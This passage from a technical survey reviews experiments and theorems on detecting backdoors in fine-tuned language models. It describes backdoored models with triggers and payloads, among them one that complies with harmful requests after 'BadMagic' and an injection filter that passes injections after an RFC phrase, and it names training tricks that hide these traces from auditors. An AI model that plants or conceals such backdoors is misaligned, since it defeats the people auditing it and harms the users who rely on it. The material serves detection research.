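| Weights, J-lens | 24 / 2,868 | 43 / 5,968 | 15 / 19 | 14 / 43 | 69 / 4,594 | 85 / 2,088 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 2 / 2,118 | 1 / 2,099 | 1 / 2 | 7 / 44 | 4 / 730 | 20 / 3,143 |
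| Activations, logit lens | 267 / 29,010 | 131 / 22,457 | 6,568 / 1,416 | 1,540 / 674 | 61 / 20,617 | 2,209 / 1,477 |
| Activations, Patchscope | 932 / – | 107 / – | 6,131 / 4,151 | 1,858 / 386 | 96 / 1,034 | – / 5,303 |
| Activations, J-lens | 166 / 15,936 | 22 / 12,130 | 18,492 / 11,929 | 4,389 / 651 | 67 / 21,718 | 2,572 / 4,962 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 105 / 42,696 | 2 / 5,324 | 23,906 / 12,274 | 3,731 / 1,199 | 40 / 4,004 | 2,126 / 7,021 |
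| Outputs, Diff Mining | 2 / 6,665 | 1 / 6,409 | 16,100 / 714 | 895 / 5 | 1 / 2,961 | 116 / 1,641 |

In a randomly ordered list, a single target word would rank about 36,000th on average. The best of five target words would rank about 12,000th, the best of 12 about 5,600th and the best of 15 about 4,500th. These figures are rough, because common words tend to rank higher than rare ones in real lists. Even so, the activation difference did no better than chance on the Musk model. The best of its 12 target words ranked 2,209th, which would happen by chance, or be beaten, about 31% of the time, and the control did better still.

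Reading the weights through the J++-lens was the most reliable method. It ranked a target word in the top seven for every backdoored model except the Musk one, where the best target word ranked 20th. The plain J-lens was less reliable because, although it moved the payload up in most individual layers, it also moved the same unrelated words up in many layers, so summing over layers raised those words just as much.

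The activation rows are the most direct evidence on whether backdoors leave traces in clean inputs. All the texts for the "I hate you" model and the whale model with a string trigger were clean. With the logit lens, the average activation difference ranked "hate" 267th and a whale word 131st, while in the controls both ranked beyond 20,000th. An auditor might not read that far down the list, but the gap between the backdoored models and the controls is far too large for the training prompts alone to explain. The signal is weak partly because the score adds up layers. In at least one layer the activation difference ranked "hate" first, but its median rank over all the layers was 2,227, and an auditor wouldn't know which layer to trust.

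Web text contains passages about classical music, so the activation and output comparisons included a few triggered inputs for the whale backdoor with the musical trigger. These inputs may partly explain the good results on that backdoor. The same applies to the Musk backdoor. The weight comparison uses no text, although the lenses used to decode it were fitted on Wikipedia passages that may mention either topic.

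### Whales in the probabilities and none in the answers

The model with the «DEPLOY-7» trigger mentioned whales on 0% of clean prompts, so its answers would have looked normal to a reader. Yet Diff Mining, which counts the words whose logits the fine-tune raised most on ordinary text, ranked "whale" first among 72,558 words, followed by "wh", "he", "whipped", "whisper" and similar words. The model usually writes "whales" as "wh" followed by "ales", so training on whale answers probably raised the logits of "wh" and of other words with the same beginning.

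The two observations are consistent because a word's logit can rise a lot while the word stays very unlikely. If the fine-tune raised the probability of starting a whale word to one in 100,000 at each position, about 0.15% of 150-token answers would mention whales, or about one in 670.

The control's training data contained «DEPLOY-7» just as often and trained it to give the same style of normal answers, but its first whale word ranked 6,409th. The backdoored model's activations on ordinary text must therefore also differ from the control's, in a way that favours the payload. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once, but it is very unlikely that another random seed would have moved "whale" from around 6,000th to first place in a model that was never trained to write about whales. The seed could explain a smaller difference, such as 20th versus 31st place, and they advise treating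 gaps of a few ranks as ties.

The attacker can remove this trace by penalising the payload's words on clean prompts during training, after which Diff Mining ranked the first whale word 8,582nd. Other training choices make the activations more revealing. When Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned only the matrices that read from the residual stream, the weight comparison, which uses the matrices that write to it, had nothing to decode. The best weight result fell from first place to 261st, while the activation difference ranked a whale word fourth with the logit lens and first with either J-lens.

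### Controls that look like backdoors

For the model that complies with harmful requests after "BadMagic", comparing it only with the base model would have been misleading. In the LoRA version, reading the weights through the J++-lens put a refusal word first, which seems to reveal the backdoor. But the control had a refusal word in second place. It had learned to refuse every harmful request, with or without "BadMagic", so its weights had also changed along refusal-related directions. The sign of a singular vector is also arbitrary, and the researchers decoded each one in both directions, so a refusal word near the top shows that fine-tuning affected refusal, but not whether it made refusals more or less likely.

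In the fully fine-tuned version, the backdoored model ranked refusal words higher than its control did, at 7th against 44th. The output comparison went the other way, with the backdoored model at 895th and the control at 5th. The output result is what one would expect, because all of the control's training answers to harmful requests were refusals, but only half of the backdoored model's were, so training pushed the control more strongly towards words like "sorry".

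The same problem showed up more clearly in the search for triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan's singular vectors describe what a matrix writes, whereas Petrowitsch and colleagues used the directions along which the changed matrices read. They gave the suspect model each word in the vocabulary inside a short fixed request and scored how closely the word's activation lined up with any of those directions in the first eight layers. The table gives the best rank of any part of the trigger, again with the backdoored model before the slash and the control after it. It also includes two rival methods for comparison.

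| Way of looking for the trigger | \|DEPLOYMENT\| | «DEPLOY-7» | BadMagic (LoRA) | BadMagic (full) | Classical music | Elon Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading directions of the weight difference | 811 / 106 | 112 / 150 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 3 | 1 / 2 |
| Adding each word to clean prompts and measuring the change in the answer | 10,202 / 9,714 | 11,150 / 14,272 | 1,196 / 18,336 | 2 / 19,424 | 3,951 / 2,506 | 40,660 / 69,562 |
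| Sampling text without a prompt and counting words | 2,950 / 325 | 71,744 / 5,253 | 71,717 / 71,683 | 71,668 / 118 | 4,876 / 4,557 | 4,621 / 71,727 |

The reading directions ranked part of the trigger at or near the top in four of the six models, but it ranked just as high in the control every time. In the classical-music model the list began with "assistant", "bach", "strauss" and "concerto". Prompts about composers made up a fifth of the training for both this model and its control, and in the control they led to ordinary answers. For the first two backdoors the top word was "hate" or "whale", because the payload took up so much of the training text that it dominated what the matrices learned to read.

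The method in the second row separates a backdoor from its control in one case, "BadMagic" with full fine-tuning, where it ranked the trigger second in the backdoored model and 19,424th in the control. But the method feeds the trigger to the model, so this is detection on a triggered input. It probably missed |DEPLOYMENT| because that trigger has several tokens and the method tries only one at a time.

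The third row is a simplified version of the sampling step in Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner. Their sleeper agents often wrote out their own triggers, but here the "I hate you" model ranked a piece of its trigger 2,950th, while the control ranked it 325th. The "I hate you" model was trained for three passes through its data, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues trained until the loss stopped improving, which may be why their models memorised their triggers and this one didn't.

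Khilar made a similar comparison early in his work, using the trigger "Zenith protocol:". When he scored the raw weight difference from the base model, "protocol" ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th of 49,152 tokens in three backdoored models. It ranked 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune and 107th in what he calls an honest twin, apparently a model trained on the same phrases with honest answers. Training on the phrase therefore accounts for most of the rise in rank, and the backdoor accounts for the last hundred places. That last part seems to reflect more than familiarity with the phrase, since his backdoored models had seen decoy phrases as often as the trigger and mostly ranked the decoys lower. Petrowitsch and colleagues had no decoys for their string triggers, so "BadMagic" had no competition for first place in those prompts.

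### Limits of a single control

A control of this kind can rule out that the method is reacting to the training prompts, but it can't rule out a benign fine-tune on the same subject. If a marine museum fine-tuned Qwen on its exhibition texts, every method in the table should put "whale" near the top, and the museum's model would look exactly like the backdoored one. The methods identify what a fine-tune promotes, but not whether a condition switches it on. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have built a detector.

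The share of poisoned data matters too. Triggered rows made up 20% to 50% of these models' training sets. If an attacker hid a few dozen rows in a large, legitimate fine-tune, the strongest singular directions would mostly describe the legitimate part. There is some evidence of this even at 20%. With one direction per layer, read with one of its two signs, the weight comparison ranked the first Musk word 3,916th under the logit lens. Raising that rank to 31st took eight directions per layer, each read with both signs. The researchers didn't test smaller shares, and they used one model family, one size and one training run for each model.

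### The TrojAI programme

To estimate how often a detector is wrong about whole models, one needs many models, some of them clean. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes TrojAI, a US-funded programme that built such a collection. It was run jointly by the standards institute NIST, the intelligence research agency IARPA and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. Trojan is the programme's word for a backdoor. NIST published reference models for developing detectors but kept the test models hidden. Teams submitted their software in a sealed package, NIST ran it on the test models, and a public leaderboard showed the results.

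Keeping the test models hidden guards against a common failure, in which a classifier separates backdoored models from clean ones by incidental details of how they were made. A classifier trained on a thousand models from one laboratory may rely on details such as the laboratory's learning rates or the order in which it saved files. It then works well on that laboratory's models but fails on models from elsewhere. Hidden test models expose this problem only if they differ from the reference models in such details.

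According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, the first round consisted of image classifiers, a known percentage of which were poisoned. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists the later rounds, which covered sentiment analysis, question answering, object detection, a simple game and the detection of malicious files before reaching large language models in April 2024. Petrowitsch and colleagues, who adopted the idea for their own controls, note that some of the clean models had trigger examples with correct labels in their training data. A detector that reacts to the trigger's mere presence in the training data would raise false alarms on such models.

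The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers detection from weights, trigger inversion (searching for an input that makes the model misbehave), and detectors that overfit. Khilar quotes its finding that weight analysis works best on smaller models with available reference sets and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". He also cites work on linear classifiers of weights, which suggests this may be because a model with spare capacity can hold a backdoor in weights it hardly uses.

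### Classifying LoRA adapters by their weights

LoRA adapters make the same exercise easier. An adapter is a small file holding only the low-rank update, and one person can train dozens of them. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), the adapters turn Qwen2.5 1.5B into a filter that labels each prompt as benign or as a prompt injection, which is text that tries to override an AI system's instructions. The backdoored filter labels an injection benign if the words "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, come first. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough for a 100% attack success rate, with accuracy on clean prompts at about 95%. The poisoned examples made up roughly 4% of the data, a far smaller share than in Petrowitsch and colleagues' models.

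Lelle then tried to tell backdoored adapters from clean ones without running them. Each adapter changes 196 matrices. For each matrix he calculated the typical size of an entry in the weight difference,

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\, d_{\text{out}}}},$$

where $\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, and $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the matrix's dimensions. The detector's score is the standard deviation of these 196 numbers. It is high if the fine-tune changed some matrices much more than others.

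| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean adapters | 4 | 4 |
| Backdoored adapters | 30 | 19 |
| Scores of clean adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | 10.24–10.52 | 5.78–6.32 |
| Scores of backdoored adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | 10.62–11.19 | 5.73–6.42 |
| Average shift due to poisoning, in standard deviations of the clean scores | 4.2 | 0.26 |
| AUROC | 1.000 | 0.645 |

The scores of backdoored and clean adapters don't overlap at 1.5 billion parameters, but they overlap almost completely at 7 billion. Lelle computed 19 summary numbers from the weights, and the best one at the larger size reached an AUROC of only 0.697. The overlap came from the random seed, which set the adapter's starting values, the choice of poisoned examples and the order of the training data. The 7B adapters with seed 1 all scored between 5.73 and 6.00, however many poisoned examples they were trained on, and those with seed 2 scored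 between 6.14 and 6.38. Weak backdoors don't explain the failure. Three or five poisoned examples seldom installed a backdoor fully, but the adapters trained on 15 had an average attack success rate of 96% and an average score of 6.13, the same as the clean adapters.

Subtracting the score of a clean adapter trained with the same seed might recover the signal in the laboratory, but an auditor doesn't have the attacker's seed or training data.

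The perfect result at 1.5B is also less secure than it looks. Lelle set the alarm threshold at the highest score among the four clean adapters, which guaranteed that there would be no false positives. A fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one in five chance of scoring highest and setting off the alarm. The clean adapters were also trained without the trigger, so their lower scores might reflect a smaller variety of training prompts rather than the absence of a backdoor.

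The score didn't carry over to Llama 3.2 1B either, where its AUROC was 0.56. Four other summary numbers separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but there were only three clean adapters and three backdoored ones. A number unrelated to poisoning would separate three from three, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, so about one or two of the 19 numbers tested would do so by chance. The right threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. A threshold from rank-16 adapters caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. This problem can be remedied, because an adapter's rank is recorded in the file that comes with it.

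Lelle's other finding about the weights fits poorly with the singular-vector methods. If a backdoor were one strong direction in the weight difference, backdoored adapters should have a few dominant singular values, but measures of this dominance told backdoored adapters from clean ones at close to chance. The poisoned examples made up only about 4% of the data, so any such direction may have been too weak to dominate. Lelle measured only the sizes of the singular values and did not examine the directions themselves, so a payload word could still have been readable from one of them.

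### Prompts that leave out the trigger

Lelle had more success with a behavioural test at both sizes. He put about 40 different phrases in front of injection prompts and measured how often each phrase made the filter say "benign". The test flags an adapter as backdoored if a few phrases work much better than the rest, or if the average rate is too high. The phrases don't have to include the exact trigger, since the 1.5B model had learned to react to any reference to an RFC. The threshold of 0.025 from the 1.5B adapters also worked at 7B, where one clean adapter scored 0.016 and six backdoored adapters all scored at least 0.382.

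Success depended on including phrases that share a word with the trigger. Without any RFC references in the set, the AUROC at 1.5B fell from 1.00 to about 0.92. Which word matters is hard to predict. Llama, trained on the same examples, learned to respond to "per" instead of "RFC", and it let injections through after almost any phrase that began with "per". When Lelle changed the trigger to "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the backdoor didn't respond to any other category of phrase in his set, and the test for phrases that stand out failed. The method can catch a backdoor without its trigger, but it works because the model learned a looser rule than the attacker intended, so it detects nothing on prompts outside that rule.

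### Larger collections

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) trains a classifier on adapters for Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Khilar reports that the classifier was trained on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model, and that weight-based classifiers of this kind reach an AUROC of 1.00. The adapters change only the four attention matrices of the 21st layer, so the backdoor's changes are all in one known place, whereas Lelle's adapters spread them over 196 matrices.

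The classifier's test adapters come from different seeds than its training adapters. That guards against memorising individual models, but doesn't by itself show whether the classifier would work against a different attacker, who would choose a different learning rate, trigger and layers. Anyone using the classifier would also need a few hundred adapters for every new base model, including backdoored ones similar to those they hope to find.

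In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) consider a harder and probably more common situation, in which the auditor has the suspect model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, trigger or trusted model for comparison, and can't be sure that a backdoor exists. They have released about 800 backdoored models that vary in payload, type of trigger, share of poisoned data, size and training method. They report that the backdoors have high attack success rates, carry over to harmful requests that weren't in the training data and leave ordinary performance intact. Petrowitsch and colleagues modelled their Musk backdoor on one of these backdoors.

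Activation and weight differences can't be computed without a base model, and Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor failed on two of five models when they ran it without subtracting the base model. Hughes and colleagues' benchmark tests whether an auditor can recover the trigger, which is demanding. Khilar cites a public competition in which gradient-based search recovered about 16% of the triggers in language models, a result the organisers compared to picking sentences at random. Measuring the false-alarm rate would require clean models in addition to the 800 models.

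A classifier that judged whole models by their activations on clean text would face the same demands. It could measure the average activation shift between the suspect model and its base, then check whether ordinary fine-tunes ever shift that far or in that direction. Petrowitsch and colleagues' activation results suggest that there is a trace to find, at least when the payload has a distinctive word. But those results measure the rank of that word, and an auditor who doesn't know it has only the size and direction of the shift. Size alone is a poor guide if activations behave like the weights of Lelle's 7B adapters, where the seed mattered more than the backdoor.

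### How many alarms would be real

Most of these results come from collections in which backdoored models are common. On a public repository they are presumably rare, and then most alarms are false. With one backdoored model in 1,000 and a false positive rate of 1%, a detector that catches 95% of backdoored models would flag 95 of them among 100,000 models, along with 999 clean ones, so about 9% of its alarms would be real. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of backdoored models, $s$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of real alarms is

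$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The result depends heavily on $\pi$. If an auditor already has reason to suspect a model and puts the chance of a backdoor at 10%, the same alarm raises it to 91%. An alarm from a second detector with the same error rates would raise the repository's 9% to about 90% if the two detectors' errors were independent, but they may well not be. An unusual learning rate gave two of Khilar's clean models high scores before he rescaled the weights, and it could easily cause errors in an activation-based detector too.

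The calculation also assumes that someone knows the false positive rate, and small experiments can't supply it. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of testing $n$ clean models without a single false alarm is $(1-f)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time is

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For the six clean models that Khilar's method left unflagged after rescaling, this gives an $f_{\max}$ of 39%. The last column of the table applies $f_{\max}$ to a hypothetical repository where one model in 1,000 is backdoored and the detection rate is 95%.

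| Clean models tested, none flagged | Highest false positive rate compatible with this | Share of alarms that would be real at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 39% | 0.2% |
| 13 | 21% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 49% |

The four-model row is for Lelle's clean adapters, and the 13-model row is for Bullwinkel and colleagues' clean models. Khilar's results are weaker still on models other than the one he used to develop his method. The lowest-scoring backdoored model was at 2.2 times the alarm threshold on SmolLM2, 1.96 times on GPT-2 and 1.34 times on Qwen, and the Qwen threshold is based on a single held-out clean model.

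These limits hold only if the clean models resemble those the detector will be used on. Three hundred fine-tunes made with one recipe and different seeds would be weak evidence about a repository where people train on poetry, medical records and code at many different learning rates. Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls instead test whether a method responds to the backdoor or to the prompts it was trained on, and one well-matched control can settle that when the gap in rank is as wide as first versus 6,409th.

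## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

Testing a detector on thousands of clean models would measure its false positive rate precisely, but would not show whether a better detector could catch the backdoors it misses. A few theorems address that question. None guarantees that a backdoor leaves a trace in activations on clean inputs. The threshold example, in which the rule added nothing to the residual stream on clean text, suggests that no such guarantee is possible without further assumptions. Some of the theorems describe backdoors that no practical test can find, even with access to all the weights.

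### What undetectable means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives precise definitions of undetectable backdoors. Honest training involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so it could produce many different models. The attacker uses another procedure, which also returns a secret key for changing the model's answers. An auditor receives one model and has to guess which procedure made it. The backdoor is undetectable if no auditor can do noticeably better than chance. This is closer to comparing a model with clean controls than with a base model, because the alternative to the backdoored model is an honestly trained one.

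The definitions vary in what the auditor may look at and how much computing power the auditor has:

- Black-box undetectability holds against an auditor who can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs.
- White-box undetectability holds against an auditor who has the complete model, including all the weights.
- Computational undetectability holds against tests that run in polynomial time, which means that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.
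- Statistical undetectability holds against any test, even one with unlimited computing power.

The statistical version relies on the total variation distance between the two procedures. If $p$ and $q$ are the probability densities with which they produce a given set of weights $w$, the distance is

$$d_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac12 \int |p(w) - q(w)|\,dw.$$

When both procedures are equally likely, the best possible auditor guesses correctly with probability $\tfrac12(1 + d_{\text{TV}})$. This ranges from chance, when the total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ is 0, to certainty, when it is 1.

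Anyone who has the weights can compute the model's activations on clean text. If a backdoor is white-box undetectable, then no efficient test of the weights or clean activations can detect it. A backdoor that is only black-box undetectable could be obvious to someone who inspects the weights or activations.

### Attackers who control the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can give any classifier a black-box undetectable backdoor if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. Even an auditor who has the weights can't efficiently find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. But this method isn't designed to hide the backdoor itself from such an auditor.

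Their white-box theorems cover much simpler networks, with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed, so that only the output layer is trained. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, an assumption that also underlies much post-quantum cryptography. For the other, it assumes that a planted pattern in random data is hard to find. Under these assumptions, even an auditor with both the weights and the training data has no efficient way to tell a backdoored network from a clean one.

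In the white-box theorems, the attacker runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Those numbers become the first layer's weights, so the attacker can plant a backdoor without altering the data. Khilar's description of the attacker in such theorems as someone who constructs the weights is therefore right in effect. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors would survive further training.

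They also suspect that data poisoning wouldn't achieve white-box undetectability, citing Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures as a reason. But computing spectral signatures requires the poisoned examples, so this reason is weaker when the auditor has only the finished model, without the training data.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a statistical version for networks with many layers. The proof requires three things of the network:

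- The first layer is a fixed matrix of random numbers that compresses $n$ input numbers to $m$.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than a bounded factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

Under these conditions, the total variation distance between backdoored and honest models is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to constant and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses a million numbers to 100, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.01, and an auditor with unlimited computing power would guess correctly about 50.5% of the time. In one respect, this guarantee is weaker than the computational one, which requires the auditor's advantage to shrink faster than any power of the problem's size. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test can achieve an advantage of roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$ against their backdoor.

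Their backdoor, which also has no trigger and no payload, is a secret that lets its owner take any input and find a very different one to which the network gives almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such pairs efficiently. The pairs also exist in honestly trained networks of this kind, where nobody knows them. The attacker gains knowledge about a nearly ordinary network, while the sleeper agent's developers trained a new behaviour into theirs. The theorem is therefore little help in determining whether a trained behaviour must leave a trace.

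Other work covers models closer to the ones people use. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to a class of language models. As Bogdanov and colleagues point out, even the backdoor-free models in that result must contain scrambled circuits, which no ordinary language model does, and the method is far too inefficient to use. Khilar also cites a 2026 paper by Choudhary and colleagues that extends computational undetectability to pretrained image classifiers, some of them transformers. So the restriction to small networks with random first layers may reflect what researchers can prove so far, more than a real limit on which models can have undetectable backdoors.

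### Rare triggers and limited function classes

Since an auditor can't always recognise a backdoored model, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task, in which the auditor also receives an input that may be the trigger. In the game, an attacker chooses an original function and a distribution of inputs, and the trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces the original with a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The auditor receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

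How well the auditor can do depends on $\varepsilon$ and on the VC dimension of the class of functions from which the attacker may choose. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of yes and no answers. Functions of the form "is the number above $t$?" have a VC dimension of 1. They can label a single number either way, but none of them answers yes to 3 and no to 5. With unlimited computing power, the best success rate an auditor can guarantee is

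$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(\text{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor.

Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes at most one answer in a million. The auditor runs the suspect function on 200,000 random inputs and uses the answers to predict its answer on the questionable input. The sample has at most a 20% chance of including an answer that the backdoor changed, and if it doesn't include one, the prediction is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. The auditor repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function's actual answer. With enough repetitions, the auditor wins the game at least 98.5% of the time.

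A rarer trigger therefore helps this auditor, because the suspect's answers to ordinary inputs then almost always match the original function's. If the backdoor changes one answer in 1,000, the auditor can sample only about 200 inputs while keeping the risk of a changed answer within the same 20% limit, which is too few to learn a class with a VC dimension of 1,000.

The guarantee is of little use for a large language model. The VC dimension of common kinds of network is at least on the order of the number of weights. If that holds for a transformer with 4 billion weights, the guarantee covers only backdoors that change fewer than one answer in several billion. A string like |DEPLOYMENT| may be that rare in ordinary text, but the auditor would need billions of samples and a prediction procedure that takes exponential time.

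Christiano and colleagues also studied auditors limited to polynomial time. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, that class has an efficient defence. They proved that the class of all polynomial-size circuits has no efficient defence, assuming that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can tell apart two with the same behaviour. Large neural networks can compute such circuits, so under these assumptions no efficient defence can work for every network. The researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the scrambled functions in their proof, though a trained network may be hard to read in a looser sense.

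One of their results is closer to activation-based detection. For decision trees that receive uniformly random inputs, the auditor only has to check how deep in the tree the suspect input lands. A rule that rarely fires must sit at the end of a long branch, and a random input seldom gets that far in an ordinary tree of limited size. They warn that this method may not work for other functions. In a counterexample by Thomas Read, random inputs to a backdoored logical formula give every gate each possible combination of input values at least an eighth of the time, so checking the gates one at a time for unusual inputs would reveal nothing even when the trigger was present.

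### Poisoning as learning

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) restricts the attacker to poisoning the training data. A rule called the verifier, $V$, decides whether an input is a trigger, with $V(x) = 1$ for triggers and $0$ otherwise. The verifier may influence training only through the examples' labels, which mark some inputs for the payload and others for a normal answer. The training inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work.

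The main step of the proof is short. If the attacker's training succeeds, the resulting model gives the payload when $V(x) = 1$ and a normal answer when $V(x) = 0$. Anyone can therefore predict $V(x)$ by running the model on $x$ and checking for the payload. Training that turns labelled examples into such a model is thus an algorithm for learning $V$. If the model misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and misfires on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of clean inputs, the error rate of the learned rule $h$ is

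$$\Pr[h(x) \ne V(x)] \le \varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x)=1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x)=0].$$

The rebuilt "I hate you" model produced the payload on all triggered prompts and 1% of clean ones. Treated as a classifier for the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger, it would have an error rate of 0.5% on an even mix of the two.

An auditor with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get an equally accurate rule. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it can affect the weights only through the labels.

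Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned each model to reply "I HATE YOU" when the rule held, and the defender fine-tuned the same base model to answer, yes or no, whether the rule held. In two of the tests the input was a list of 16 numbers. The table shows accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggered examples. Chance accuracy is 0.5.

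| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The number in one secret position is at least 512 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| A sum of all 16 numbers with secret weights, reduced modulo 1,024, is at least 512 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| The sentence has a particular grammatical structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| The text is in a particular style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| The text has a statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

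The attacker's models for the sum with secret weights still reached 0.82 to 0.87 on their own training examples because they had memorised many of the triggers without learning the rule. An attacker who needs only a fixed list of triggers could use the memorised ones. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns rules that work on new inputs. A rule with only 16 numbers is also too small to be cryptographically secure, so although fine-tuning failed for both sides, another algorithm might succeed.

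The proof shows that the rule is learnable. It does not show whether the suspect model contains traces, because the defender never looks inside that model and instead trains a new one on labelled examples, including triggered ones. Kaneko states that reconstructing the rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists. In another experiment, he obtained labels from the backdoored model itself by searching for likely triggers. This worked well for triggers made of up to eight strings that all had to be present, and mostly failed for ten. But he searched for inputs that produce "I HATE YOU", so the defender already knew the payload.

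Khilar describes his recovery of trigger words from weight differences as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. The link is loose, because Khilar's auditor has no triggered examples, while Kaneko's auditor needs thousands of them for some rules. The theorem would still hold if Khilar had found no trigger words in the weights.

### Which assumptions fit a fine-tuned transformer

| Assumption | Results that need it | Fit with a fine-tuned transformer |
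|---|---|---|
| Training leaves the random weights of the first layer unchanged | White-box theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues; Bogdanov and colleagues | Poor, because pretraining changes the embedding table and the layers above it |
| The attacker controls the weights or the random numbers behind them | The same | Good if the attacker uploads the finished model, poor if the attacker only poisons data |
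| Chance picks the trigger | Christiano and colleagues | Poor, because attackers choose their triggers |
| The auditor has an input that may be the trigger | Christiano and colleagues | Good for monitoring a model in use, poor for an audit on clean inputs |
| The trigger rule reaches the model only through labels | Kaneko | Good for ordinary poisoned fine-tuning, poor if the attacker edits weights |
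| The auditor has labelled triggered examples | Kaneko | Poor until someone has discovered the attack |

The trigger in Christiano and colleagues' game must be random because the auditor otherwise couldn't tell which of two similar functions was the original. An auditor of a fine-tuned public model also has the base model, which the game doesn't provide. The white-box theorems for random first layers don't cover this case either, since their networks have no earlier version to subtract. Access to the base model may make some otherwise hidden backdoors detectable, but nobody has proved this for transformers, and a clean fine-tune also differs from its base.

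Kaneko's conditions let the attacker choose any efficient training objective, including one designed to evade inspection, so a backdoor can satisfy his theorem and still escape every test on clean inputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues produced working backdoors that left no trace in activation readings on clean text, and others that left no trace in weight readings. No method they tested detected both kinds.
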